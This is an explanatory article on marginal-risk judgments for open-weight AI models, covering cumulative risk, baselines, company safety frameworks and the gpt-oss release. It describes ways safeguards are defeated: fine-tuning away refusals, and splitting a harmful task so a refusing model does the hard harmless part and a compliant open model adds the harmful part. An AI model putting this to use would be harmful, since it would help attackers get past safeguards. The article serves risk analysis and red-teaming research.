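# Cumulative, aggregate and tail risks in marginal-risk judgments of open AI models

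## What is marginal risk, and what is it accused of leaving out?

Marginal risk is the risk that releasing an artificial intelligence (AI) model adds to a baseline, the state of the world with which an assessor compares the release. Developers and governments use the concept mainly to judge open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Absolute risk, by contrast, is the total risk from all sources. A release can add very little risk even where absolute risk is high, because other tools already make the same harm possible. Critics say that the concept, as people use it, understates risk that builds up over many releases, harm that is small for each person but large in total, and rare catastrophes.

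A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer of a closed model keeps them private and lets users reach the model only through a service, usually an app or a programming interface (API) to which customers send requests. Some developers give customers more access by letting them fine-tune a closed model (train it further on their own examples) without handing over the weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts.

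A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up control of the model. Users can fine-tune away its refusals of harmful requests and run it on their own machines, where the developer can't watch or stop them. The developer also can't take the weights back. The previous edition of the review, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), pointed out that Llama 3.1 405B, a leading open-weight model of 2024, fits on a USB stick.

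### Origin and rationale

The current concept of marginal risk comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which defines it as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond that from closed models or older technologies such as web search. In the paper's standard example, an open language model can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but so can the internet. Whether the model is dangerous therefore depends on what it gives an attacker that a search engine would not.

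The procedure that Kapoor and colleagues propose has six steps. An assessor names the threat and the likely attacker, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of what open models add, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete. They then assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexualised images of real people, because users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and then share the fine-tuned model with people who have no technical skill.

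In this literature, "marginal" means "additional", as in economics, not "small". Some readers took the paper to mean that open models pose little risk, and its authors had to explain that they were only making a comparison and that the risk still needed to be assessed in advance.

The idea spread quickly. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration built a report to the President on open-weight models around it, as Meta and Microsoft had urged. Companies have an interest in a test that excuses harm their rivals' products also allow, but the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on pandemics, supported the comparison too. In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* recorded a "high-level consensus" that assessors should judge the risks of openness in marginal terms. The 2026 edition gave the idea weaker support, describing marginal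 risk as one approach among others, and a complex one in practice.

Marginal risk is still used despite these criticisms. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, scales its precautions to marginal risk. It calls for the most intensive testing when an open-weight model exceeds the best closed models, and much lighter measures when the model falls well below them.

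One argument for judging marginal risk is that restricting a release can prevent only the harm that would not have happened anyway. Early studies of uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from using a model, illustrate this. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, people with internet access alone found information related to bioweapons at about the same rate as people who also had a 2023 chatbot. An assessor who counted every dangerous fact in the chatbot's answers would have blamed the chatbot for information that a search engine already supplied. Models have improved greatly since then, and the result does not carry over to current ones. NTIA also argued that the comparison is fairer, because without it governments might put stricter rules on open models than on alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. The agency added that the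 existence of equally unsafe systems does not by itself make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

The other argument is that relative risk can be easier to assess than absolute risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) call the marginal approach sensible in general, although their brief, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, is generally critical. They note that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so nobody can put a firm number on a model's absolute risk, but a comparison can be informative even when both totals are uncertain. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) reason similarly in *MARIA* about AI systems that replace an existing process. Scoring the old and new systems against true outcomes may be impractical because those outcomes may arrive late, cost too much to collect or never become known. Comparing the two systems directly avoids the need for them.

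Williams and colleagues cite a precedent in European transport regulation, the French principle GAMAB, under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The analogy to open-weight models is weak. A new signalling system replaces the old one and removes its risk, so a rule of "no worse than before" keeps total risk from rising. But older open-weight models stay in circulation when a new one is released, and people can use both.

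### Expected harm

To see what a marginal assessment ought to contain, it helps to write the risk down. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a formula for each kind of attack:

expected harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the average harm from a success. The harm that AI adds is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm at the baseline, summed over all kinds of attack. The same subtraction gives the harm that a single model adds. The table applies it to two kinds of attack using invented numbers.

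| Kind of attack | Attempts per year (N) | Probability of success (P) | Harm per success (h) | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, without the model | 1,000 | 2% | $50,000 | $1 million |
| Fraud, with the model | 1,200 | 2.5% | $50,000 | $1.5 million |
| Sabotage, without the model | 10 | 0.01% | $10 billion | $10 million |
| Sabotage, with the model | 10 | 0.02% | $10 billion | $20 million |

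The model raises the number of fraud attempts by a fifth and their success rate by a quarter. These factors multiply, so expected harm rises by half, which is a marginal risk of $500,000 a year. An assessor who looked only at the success rate would miss part of the increase.

Anterola and colleagues also multiply AI-enabled harm by an exposure factor for the form of release, set at 1 for ordinary public access through an API. The factor is below 1 when only approved customers have access. It can be above 1 for open weights, because users can copy the model, strip its safeguards and build it into automated tools. This factor separates the harm a model adds to a world without it from the harm open release adds compared with closed release of the same model. The phrase "marginal risk of an open model" tends to conflate the two. If the safeguards on the closed version work badly, the first can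 be large while the second is close to zero.

### Three objections

Critics of marginal-risk judgments often make several complaints at once. At least three of these complaints rest on different reasoning, and a reply to one does not answer the others.

The objection from accumulation concerns the choice of baseline over time. Suppose the model in the table is released, and a year later a better one raises the expected harm from fraud from $1.5 million to $2 million. The second release adds $500,000, just as the first did, so if that increase was acceptable before, it is acceptable now. But expected harm has doubled since before the first release, and both calculations are correct. The official American definition includes the moving baseline, since NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it exceeds the risk from weights that developers have already released. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and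 Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025), Alaga and Chen found that developers often don't make clear whether they are using a fixed pre-AI baseline or a post-AI baseline that moves with each release.

The objection from aggregation is that a small average effect can add up to a large total harm, and it would apply even to a single release. In the table, the model raises a fraudster's chance of success by half a percentage point. If fraudsters made a million attempts a year, that would mean 5,000 more successes and $250 million more harm. Yet a researcher would struggle to detect the increase. At the usual statistical settings (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect), a trial would need nearly 14,000 people in each group. A trial with a few hundred would most likely find no significant uplift, even if the model caused that much additional harm.

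The tail-risk objection is about the gap between typical and expected outcomes. In the sabotage rows, an attack succeeds about once in 1,000 years without the model and about once in 500 with it. In nearly every year, no attack succeeds either way, so an assessor who asks what usually happens, or what has happened so far, will find that the model makes no difference. But the model adds $10 million a year in expected harm from sabotage, twenty times what it adds through fraud. How much weight such a figure deserves depends on whether harms follow a fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme events are common enough to dominate the average.

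David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, also makes a moral objection in his newsletter post *marginal risk is bs*. He argues that a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic is not excused just because another laboratory is equally careless. Krueger grants that thinking on the margin is sometimes appropriate, but his objection is about responsibility, so calculating marginal risk more accurately would not answer it.

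### How much the formula can absorb

In principle, the formula already covers two of the objections. It accounts for aggregate harm by multiplying by N, so a small change in P counts once for every attempt. It accounts for tail risk by summing over all kinds of attack, including those with a tiny P and an enormous h. An assessor who leaves out either one has done an incomplete marginal analysis, which is the assessor's error and does not refute the concept. The dispute over aggregate harm and tail risk is therefore largely about how assessors apply the concept in practice.

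Accumulation is different, because the formula takes the baseline as given and an assessor can choose a fixed one. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues compare AI-assisted harm with a world without AI, in which they estimate annual damages at around $500 billion (with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion). This comparison also counts the contribution of every earlier model, but it no longer isolates what the next release would change, and somebody must then compare the total with a limit. The *International AI Safety Report* asked for such a limit, a stable threshold of tolerable risk, as a precondition of marginal analysis. Part of this objection is therefore about principle, namely whether a release decision should depend on the risk the release adds or on the total risk that results.

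The numbers are hard to get in practice, which is a serious problem in itself. Uplift studies and capability tests mostly help estimate P, and only for the task tested. They do not measure how many people will try or how bad a success would be. Anterola and colleagues describe all their settings for cyberattacks as their own illustrative judgments. For biological weapons, where the fear of rare catastrophe is strongest, they found the evidence too weak to support any quantitative threshold.

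This weakens the argument that differences are easier to measure than totals. Even if a test shows convincingly that a model doubles an attacker's chance of success, the marginal risk depends on the chance without the model. In the sabotage example, doubling adds $10 million a year if the original chance was 0.01% and $1 million if it was 0.001%, and only an estimate of the absolute risk can show which figure is right. Such tests can still rank models by how much they help attackers, which is enough for some decisions.

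Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework does not cover risks nobody has thought of yet, and that it does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, so it cannot settle on its own whether a developer should release a model. NTIA added that researchers mostly study models that are already released, and that their results can support only limited conclusions about unreleased ones. Evidence strong enough to justify withholding a model's weights may therefore arrive only after the developer has published them.

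## How can every release look acceptable while total risk grows?

Published weights stay in circulation, so each open-weight model becomes part of the baseline for the next one. In the earlier fraud example, two releases that each passed the same test doubled expected harm. Over a longer series, the total can rise much further.

### The arithmetic

Let R₀ be the total risk before the first release, Rₙ the total after n releases, and m₁, m₂ and so on the marginal risk of each release, measured against the world just before it. Then

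Rₙ = R₀ + m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ

Every release can look acceptable while total risk grows because marginal risk, by definition, counts only the risk that each release adds. This holds for any kind of model. If the starting risk is R₀ and a rule lets each release add at most c, the rule guarantees only that total risk after n releases is at most R₀ + n × c. Since the rule does not limit the number of releases, it does not limit total risk.

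Suppose the annual risk of some catastrophe starts at 0.1%, and a regulator allows any release that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points. Twenty releases that each add that much bring the annual risk to 2.1%. The chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is about 1% at the starting level and about 19% at the final level. Yet the twentieth release raises the annual risk by only 5% in relative terms, from 2.0% to 2.1%, whereas the first release added the same amount and doubled the risk.

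A regulator might instead allow each release to raise risk by up to 10% of its current level. If every release used the full allowance, risk would be 6.7 times the starting level after 20 releases. The increases are small at first because 10% of a small risk is small, but they grow with the total. Risk would double about every seven releases, and from the 39th release onwards it would be higher than under the rule that allows 0.1 points each time.

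| Releases so far | Annual risk if each adds 0.1 points | Latest rise, relative to the level before | Annual risk if each adds 10% | Latest rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | – | 0.10% | – |
| 1 | 0.20% | 100% | 0.11% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1.10% | 10% | 0.26% | 0.02 |
| 20 | 2.10% | 5% | 0.67% | 0.06 |
| 40 | 4.10% | 2.5% | 4.53% | 0.41 |

Another defect of relative limits is that they allow larger increases as existing risk grows. A regulator applying the 10% limit to the series in which every release adds 0.1 points would block a release at the starting level, where 0.1 points doubles the risk, but allow the same addition once annual risk had reached 1%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms for a related reason: a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

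*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk, and calls comparing each open-weight release with the previous one a "slippery slope". Growth is exponential under the 10% rule, but under a fixed limit per release, risk grows linearly with the number of releases and speeds up over time only if developers release models more often.

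These examples also assume that nothing reduces risk between releases, but defenders fix software flaws, banks improve their fraud checks and governments prepare for epidemics. If defenders removed 5% of the current risk before each new release, the series with steps of 0.1 points would level off at about 2%, where each round of defence removes as much risk as a release adds. Under the 10% rule, risk would still grow, to 2.4 times the starting level after 20 releases. Whether risk accumulates therefore depends on the pace of defence, which an assessment of a single release does not measure.

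Developers can give defenders more time by releasing a model in stages. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3, letting vetted security partners test the model first, then widening access, and publishing the weights last. Staging does not make the published weights less capable, but it lets defenders remove some of the risk before attackers get the weights.

### Fixed and moving baselines

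In such a series, a model's marginal risk depends heavily on whether it is measured against a pre-AI or a post-AI baseline, a distinction Alaga and Chen draw in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. The post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available, so the twentieth model in the 0.1-point series adds only 0.1 points to it. The same model adds 2.0 points to a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, if it can do everything that the earlier models can.

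Alaga and Chen warn that a shift towards post-AI baselines can make each model look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives risk, and be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Developers can do the last of these only if someone tracks the combined risk.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, called this problem "risk creep" in a 2025 report on risk thresholds. Several models can each stay below the threshold for a significant new risk and still together raise risk significantly. At the time, members used different baselines. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk before safeguards, while Microsoft compared models with currently available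 tools, including open-weight models. The same model could therefore look dangerous under one company's policy but not under another's.

The Frontier Model Forum also objected to fixed baselines, partly because threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI. If fraud has grown since 2023 because more people bank online, an assessor who compares today with 2023 will wrongly blame AI for the increase. The assessor can avoid this error by estimating what today's world would be like without AI, but the estimate will be uncertain because nobody can observe that world.

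A more serious objection is that a fixed baseline can handicap careful developers. Suppose a careful company refuses to release any model that adds more than 0.5 points to pre-AI risk, and less careful companies have already added 1 point. If the careful company builds a model that equals the best one available, it can't release the model under its own rule, even though the release might add almost nothing to current risk.

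Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that successive increases in risk can compound into a substantial rise in total risk even if each looks acceptable. Tse and colleagues repeat the warning, citing that report. Their agreement is notable because Z.AI, which co-wrote their framework, publishes open-weight models. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend in capabilities has changed the appropriate threshold for release.

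Their own framework shows why such reviews are necessary. It ties the intensity of testing to the best closed models, so a model of given ability qualifies for lighter testing as those models improve. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the leading open ones. A model that would need the most intensive testing today could therefore count as ordinary within a year or two, although it would be just as useful to an attacker. The framework limits this drift by saying that developers must suspend any release that crosses a "red line", an unacceptable outcome in an area such as biology or hacking.

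All these warnings rest on the same reasoning, and some of their authors cite one another. The warnings show that a moving baseline can hide a large increase in risk, but none measures how large the increase has been.

### The release of gpt-oss

OpenAI faced this problem when it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who knew how to retrain the model and had at least a million dollars' worth of computing power, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They trained the model to refuse almost no harmful requests, without weakening its general abilities. They then trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology, using web browsing and specialist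 data, and in hacking, using 264 challenges from security competitions.

The comparison models were OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On four internal biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 once, by one point, and scored lower on the other three. It was clearly better than the open models at finding faults in laboratory procedures, and about level with or slightly ahead of the best of them on the other tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, ran four more tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. On hacking tests, no version of gpt-oss beat o3, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

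Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models as they did gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models. The comparison therefore probably overstated the marginal risk of gpt-oss, which makes their finding that this risk was small more credible.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) presents the release decision as two questions. The first was whether attackers could bring the model up to the company's "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful additional help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss-120b stayed below High even after retraining. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. OpenAI found that on most tests another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's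 level.

The second question uses a post-AI baseline. The first sets a limit that should not change when a competitor releases a better model, but that limit depends on what "additional help" means. If assessors count existing open models as help novices already have, a new model can be more capable than its predecessors and still fall below High, because the alternatives have improved too.

Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk of gpt-oss to be small, but warned that their results were noisy and that developers should also consider absolute risk. Otherwise, they wrote, a series of open-weight releases could gradually push capabilities to high or critical levels without any single clear jump.

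The baseline was already changing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so its tests did not include them. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel describe OpenAI's approach as based on a "moving target". They point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks of the gpt-oss release, without presenting comparable evaluations. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much those models added to the risk.

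Open models have since moved past gpt-oss, which did not match even o3, a closed model OpenAI released in April 2025. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open models trail closed ones by less than a year. If so, the best open models of late 2026 are at least as capable overall as the closed models of late 2025. By mid-2026, open models would have reached the general level of ChatGPT Agent, another closed system, which OpenAI was already treating as High in biology in July 2025. General benchmarks do not measure how much a model helps with weapons, so this does not prove that an open model has crossed the High threshold, but it does show how quickly open models can approach a level that OpenAI considered dangerous, even when no single release is responsible for the whole advance.

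### Why the build-up can go unnoticed

Measurement error can hide small increases in capability. Wallace and colleagues report that on some tests the margin of error was several percentage points, which made it hard to tell whether two models were equally capable. Suppose a test cannot detect differences of less than 5 points, and each new open model scores 3 points higher than the last. Every developer can then truthfully report no detectable difference from the best existing model, even though the score rises by 30 points over ten releases. A developer who also compared the new model with one from several years earlier would easily see the rise.

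Williams and colleagues call this gradual build-up a "boiling frog" effect, after the story of a frog that fails to notice slowly heating water. They consider it plausible, especially if no regulator or other body monitors the total. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the same image and contrasts AI companies' practice with established risk management, in which organisations use explicit methods to set a tolerable level of risk. An organisation that compares the risk remaining after safeguards with that level can notice a rise even if each increase is small.

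Small steps also have an advantage when a harm is common, because a gradual rise gives defenders early evidence and time to respond, which one large jump would not. Banks, for example, can see fraud losses growing from one quarter to the next. But this does not work for rare catastrophes. If the 20 releases in the earlier example, each adding 0.1 points, come out once a year, annual risk rises to 21 times its starting level, yet there is still a 79% chance that no catastrophe happens in those 20 years. People could easily mistake that clean record for evidence that the releases were safe.

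### Smaller steps and more developers

Krueger argues in *marginal risk is bs* that developers can get around a limit on marginal risk by taking smaller steps at the same pace. A model that adds 0.5 points of risk would fail a limit of 0.1 points, but five successive versions that add 0.1 points each would all pass and leave the world with the same total risk. Developers can do this without being dishonest, because they already have commercial reasons to publish frequent updates, and a limit on each release is another reason. Krueger notes that a limit on how fast risk may rise would avoid the problem, but says he has not seen anyone propose one.

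He also argues that a limit on each developer allows more total risk as the number of developers grows. If ten companies each raise risk by 1% in a month, he writes, the combined increase is 10%. Compounded over a year, risk would more than triple, even though each company kept to the same apparently strict limit. One company acting alone would raise it by about 13%.

The multiplication assumes that the companies' contributions are separate, but they often overlap. An attacker who already has one capable open model gains little from nine similar ones, so ten near-identical releases might raise the risk of misuse only slightly more than one would. Having more developers adds the most risk when they keep overtaking one another, because each new leading model gives attackers something new. Similar models can still add some risk if they have different strengths that an attacker can combine.

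### When several developers could each cause the same disaster

Krueger also argued that, with only three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. He thought that dividing a risk of human extinction by such a small number would not make it acceptable. A reader replied that the marginal share could be much smaller, because the disaster might be overdetermined, meaning it would happen even without any one of its causes.

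The reader imagined developers who each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligent AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The first to succeed decides the outcome, and there is a 10% chance that its system is aligned well enough with human interests not to kill everyone. With three developers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, and the chance of disaster is 90% of that, or 89.28%. With two developers, the chance of disaster is 86.4%, so the third adds only 2.88 percentage points, far less than a third of the total.

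The calculation is correct, and Krueger accepted that his own had been too simple. But it exposes a weakness in marginal reasoning. Each of the three developers can truthfully say that dropping out alone would reduce the risk by only 2.88 points. Those reductions add up to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the total risk, yet if all three developers dropped out, the whole 89.28 points would disappear. Each developer's marginal risk is small only because the others have already made disaster very likely.

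If developers are counted in order of entry, the first adds 72 points to the risk, the second 14.4 and the third 2.88. These additions sum to the total given by the accumulation formula, so overdetermination does not contradict that formula. Overdetermination means that later additions can shrink as the total approaches certainty.

Williams and colleagues offer an analogy from liability law. A worker spends time in five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable. The analogy shows that someone can be responsible for a harm even if their marginal effect is small, but not that one owner's precautions would have saved the worker.

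When risks are small, overdetermination hardly matters. Williams and colleagues use the example of two models that each carry an independent 1% chance of escaping human control. The chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%, so the second model adds almost as much risk as the first, and Krueger's simple division is close to correct.

Krueger also pointed out that the risks are not independent. Developers use similar technology, so if one company's system turns out to be unsafe, the others' probably will too. In the extreme case, where everything depends on whether the shared technology is safe, the first developer creates the entire risk and later ones add nothing to its probability. Like overdetermination, this correlation makes the marginal risk of an additional developer smaller than simple division suggests. But he added that more developers means more competition, which could push all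 of them to take greater risks. A calculation that keeps each developer's chance of failure fixed leaves out this effect.

### What one developer's restraint can change

One developer cannot return risk to an earlier baseline by withholding a model. If ten of the 20 releases have taken place and annual risk has risen from 0.1% to 1.1%, withholding the eleventh model keeps the risk at 1.1% at best. If another company publishes a similar model, withholding it only delays the increase. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting platforms can remove a model, which is an obstacle for casual users, but determined people can still find or keep copies.

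A company deciding about one model has good reason to consider marginal risk, because withholding the eleventh model would not undo the effects of the first ten. But a government deciding whether to allow all 20 releases determines whether annual risk stays at 0.1% or rises to 2.1%, so the marginal risk of allowing them is 2.0 percentage points. If the government relied on the 0.1 points that each company reports, it would underestimate the effect of its decision by a factor of 20. Delay also reduces how much risk it can prevent, since stopping releases after ten models are public avoids only 1.0 of those 2.0 points.

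## Does matching what a rival has already released add no risk?

If a rival has already released a dangerous model, a company can argue that releasing an equally capable model with equally weak safeguards adds no risk, because anyone who wants to cause harm can use the rival's. The comparison is with a post-AI baseline consisting of a single competitor's model. Companies can use this argument to justify releasing a new model or weakening the safeguards on one already in use.

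In the simplest case, releasing a model that matches a rival's adds no risk. If 1,000 fraudsters use the rival's model and some of them switch to an identical one, the number of attempts, their chance of success and the harm per success all stay the same. The release can add risk if the new model reaches more people or helps them in ways the rival's could not.

### What company policies allow

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, which describe how they intend to manage severe risks from their models. Williams and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six referred to competitors' models, openly or by implication. The six came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Amazon's reference is the vaguest because it compares its models with "existing tools", which might include rival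 models.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 the company widened the exception. It said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. In that case, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

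Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks below acceptable levels. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. If it judges the industry's total risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by its small marginal contribution, it must publish its comparison with competitors, the role this played in the decision, the benefits of proceeding and its efforts to promote regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate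 body that elects some of the directors, must both approve it.

The new policy also commits Anthropic to be stricter in some cases because of competitors. If Anthropic builds a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that it is well ahead of competitors, it will delay the model until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed those measures, but this commitment no longer applies if even one competitor lacks them. For models of any capability, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's clearly better safeguard when it could do so at similar or lower cost, though it will not necessarily delay a model for this.

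The "Marginal risk" section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) applies when another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, but only if it has rigorously confirmed the situation and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are. As Fortune (2025) reported, OpenAI would therefore consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

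Under a less discussed part of the framework, OpenAI's safety advisers also consider the baseline risk from other companies' deployments whenever they judge whether safeguards are sufficient. This part does not repeat the conditions about public acknowledgement, so a rival's weak safeguards could influence an ordinary release decision without the public learning of it.

In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European legal requirements. For biological and chemical weapons, it measures the help a model gives novices against the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, a rival's release can't make a model count as less dangerous, although it might still affect which safeguards OpenAI requires. In August the company said it would revise the Preparedness Framework. It was still using the existing thresholds on 1 September, when, according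 to its *Path to Astra*, Astra became its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking.

Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but continued to say that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant developers use them, and that a model may need less security if its capabilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of public models with weaker security. Anterola and colleagues still used the September version when they compared company thresholds in July 2026.

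Meta's February 2025 framework classes a model's risk as critical only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this definition allows two equally dangerous models to both avoid the label, because an attacker without access to one could use the other. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

### Checking that a rival's safeguards are weaker

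To use such a clause properly, a company must first establish that the rival's model is dangerous enough, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise total risk. Williams and colleagues argue that each judgment is difficult and that the frameworks do not explain how companies would make them.

Companies struggle to measure even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections before determining whether the model had definitely crossed the relevant threshold. A company assessing a competitor's model often has to rely on weaker evidence, such as published test results that are incomplete, not comparable with its own or flattering to the developer. Companies can reduce this problem by testing one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

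Safeguards are harder still to compare. A competitor may keep some of them secret, and an outsider testing its model can't see all the monitoring behind it. A company is therefore likely to underestimate a competitor's protections, which is convenient if it wants to save money. Open-weight models are easier to check because anyone can download one and test how easily its refusals can be removed.

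### Whether attackers would use the rival's model anyway

Williams and colleagues give a non-exhaustive list of three conditions that must hold for total misuse risk to stay level when a company lowers its safeguards to match an equally capable rival. Attackers must know about the riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

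Suppose 1,000 people a year want an AI model's help with fraud. The rival's unprotected model is available to all of them, but only 400 know what it can do and are able to run it. If a company with a famous, easy-to-use product lowers its safeguards to the same level, all 1,000 can get help. That is 600 more than before, even though the most dangerous model in the world is no more dangerous.

Some kinds of attackers are less likely than others to know about existing models. Someone planning a serious attack has good reason to search for the least restricted model, and open models are easy to find. A person who acts on impulse is more likely to try the chatbot already on their phone and to give up if it refuses. Even a careful attacker may not know which model best suits their purpose, because published information about a model may omit its dangerous abilities.

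Williams and colleagues think that switching models is probably easy in most cases, but note that moving from a closed model to an open one can be relatively difficult. Large open models need expensive hardware and some technical skill. Attackers can avoid much of this by paying a company to host the model for them, though a host may keep records or block accounts.

The three conditions don't account for the permanence of an open release. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights because a rival's closed model of equal ability has weak safeguards. On the day of release, the two models may be equally useful to an attacker. The rival can later repair its safeguards or ban the attacker, but the company can't recall the weights. A comparison made on one day therefore leaves out the lasting risk of open release. This problem doesn't arise when the rival's weights are already public, as in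 OpenAI's comparisons of gpt-oss with other open models.

### Combining models

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies an attacker with access to both a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker model that mostly complies. Many harmful tasks contain a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful part, so the attacker can give the first to the capable model and the second to the weaker one.

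In their main test, an attacker tried to produce a working program with a deliberate security flaw. They used 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each, making 300 tasks. The attacker first asked a Claude 3 model for a secure program, without mentioning the flaw, and then asked an open-weight model to add the flaw. As a control, the researchers gave each model the whole task, both in a single request and divided into steps. This let them separate the effect of combining models from the effect of breaking up the task.

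Claude 3 Opus, the strongest of the capable models, never succeeded alone because it refused. For each open model, the table shows the better of the two single-model results and that model's success rate with help from Opus.

| Open-weight model | Best result alone | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |
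| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |

The jump from 3.3% to 42.7% overstates what Opus added for a well-informed attacker, who could already succeed about 25% of the time with Mixtral alone. The best combination still roughly doubled that rate, to about 50%, without Claude producing anything harmful.

Jones and colleagues also combined models to create explicit images, hacking scripts and manipulative tweets. For tasks that people find hard to divide up, they automated the method. A weak model generated related but harmless problems, a stronger model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions to attempt the original task. The combinations again did much better than either model alone.

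The models are now several generations old, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current ones. In the programming test, GPT-4 rather than security experts judged the answers, and Claude 3 Opus had helped write the problems. The larger increases are too big for small scoring errors to explain, but GPT-4 could have inflated them if it often mistook broken programs for working ones.

The experiment doesn't directly test the case of a company matching its rival, because it paired a strong, protected model with a weak, unprotected one. An attacker would gain no such advantage from combining two identical unprotected models. But competing models are rarely identical, even when their overall scores are equal. If one is better at programming and the other at planning, an attacker might do more with both than with either alone. An evaluator would have to test the models together to find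 out how much more.

The result also shows that a model can refuse every harmful request and still supply the difficult, innocent parts of a harmful task. Jones and colleagues conclude that the marginal risk of even a well-aligned model could be large. They recommend that developers keep testing combinations of models after release, since a competitor's new model can make an older one more useful to attackers.

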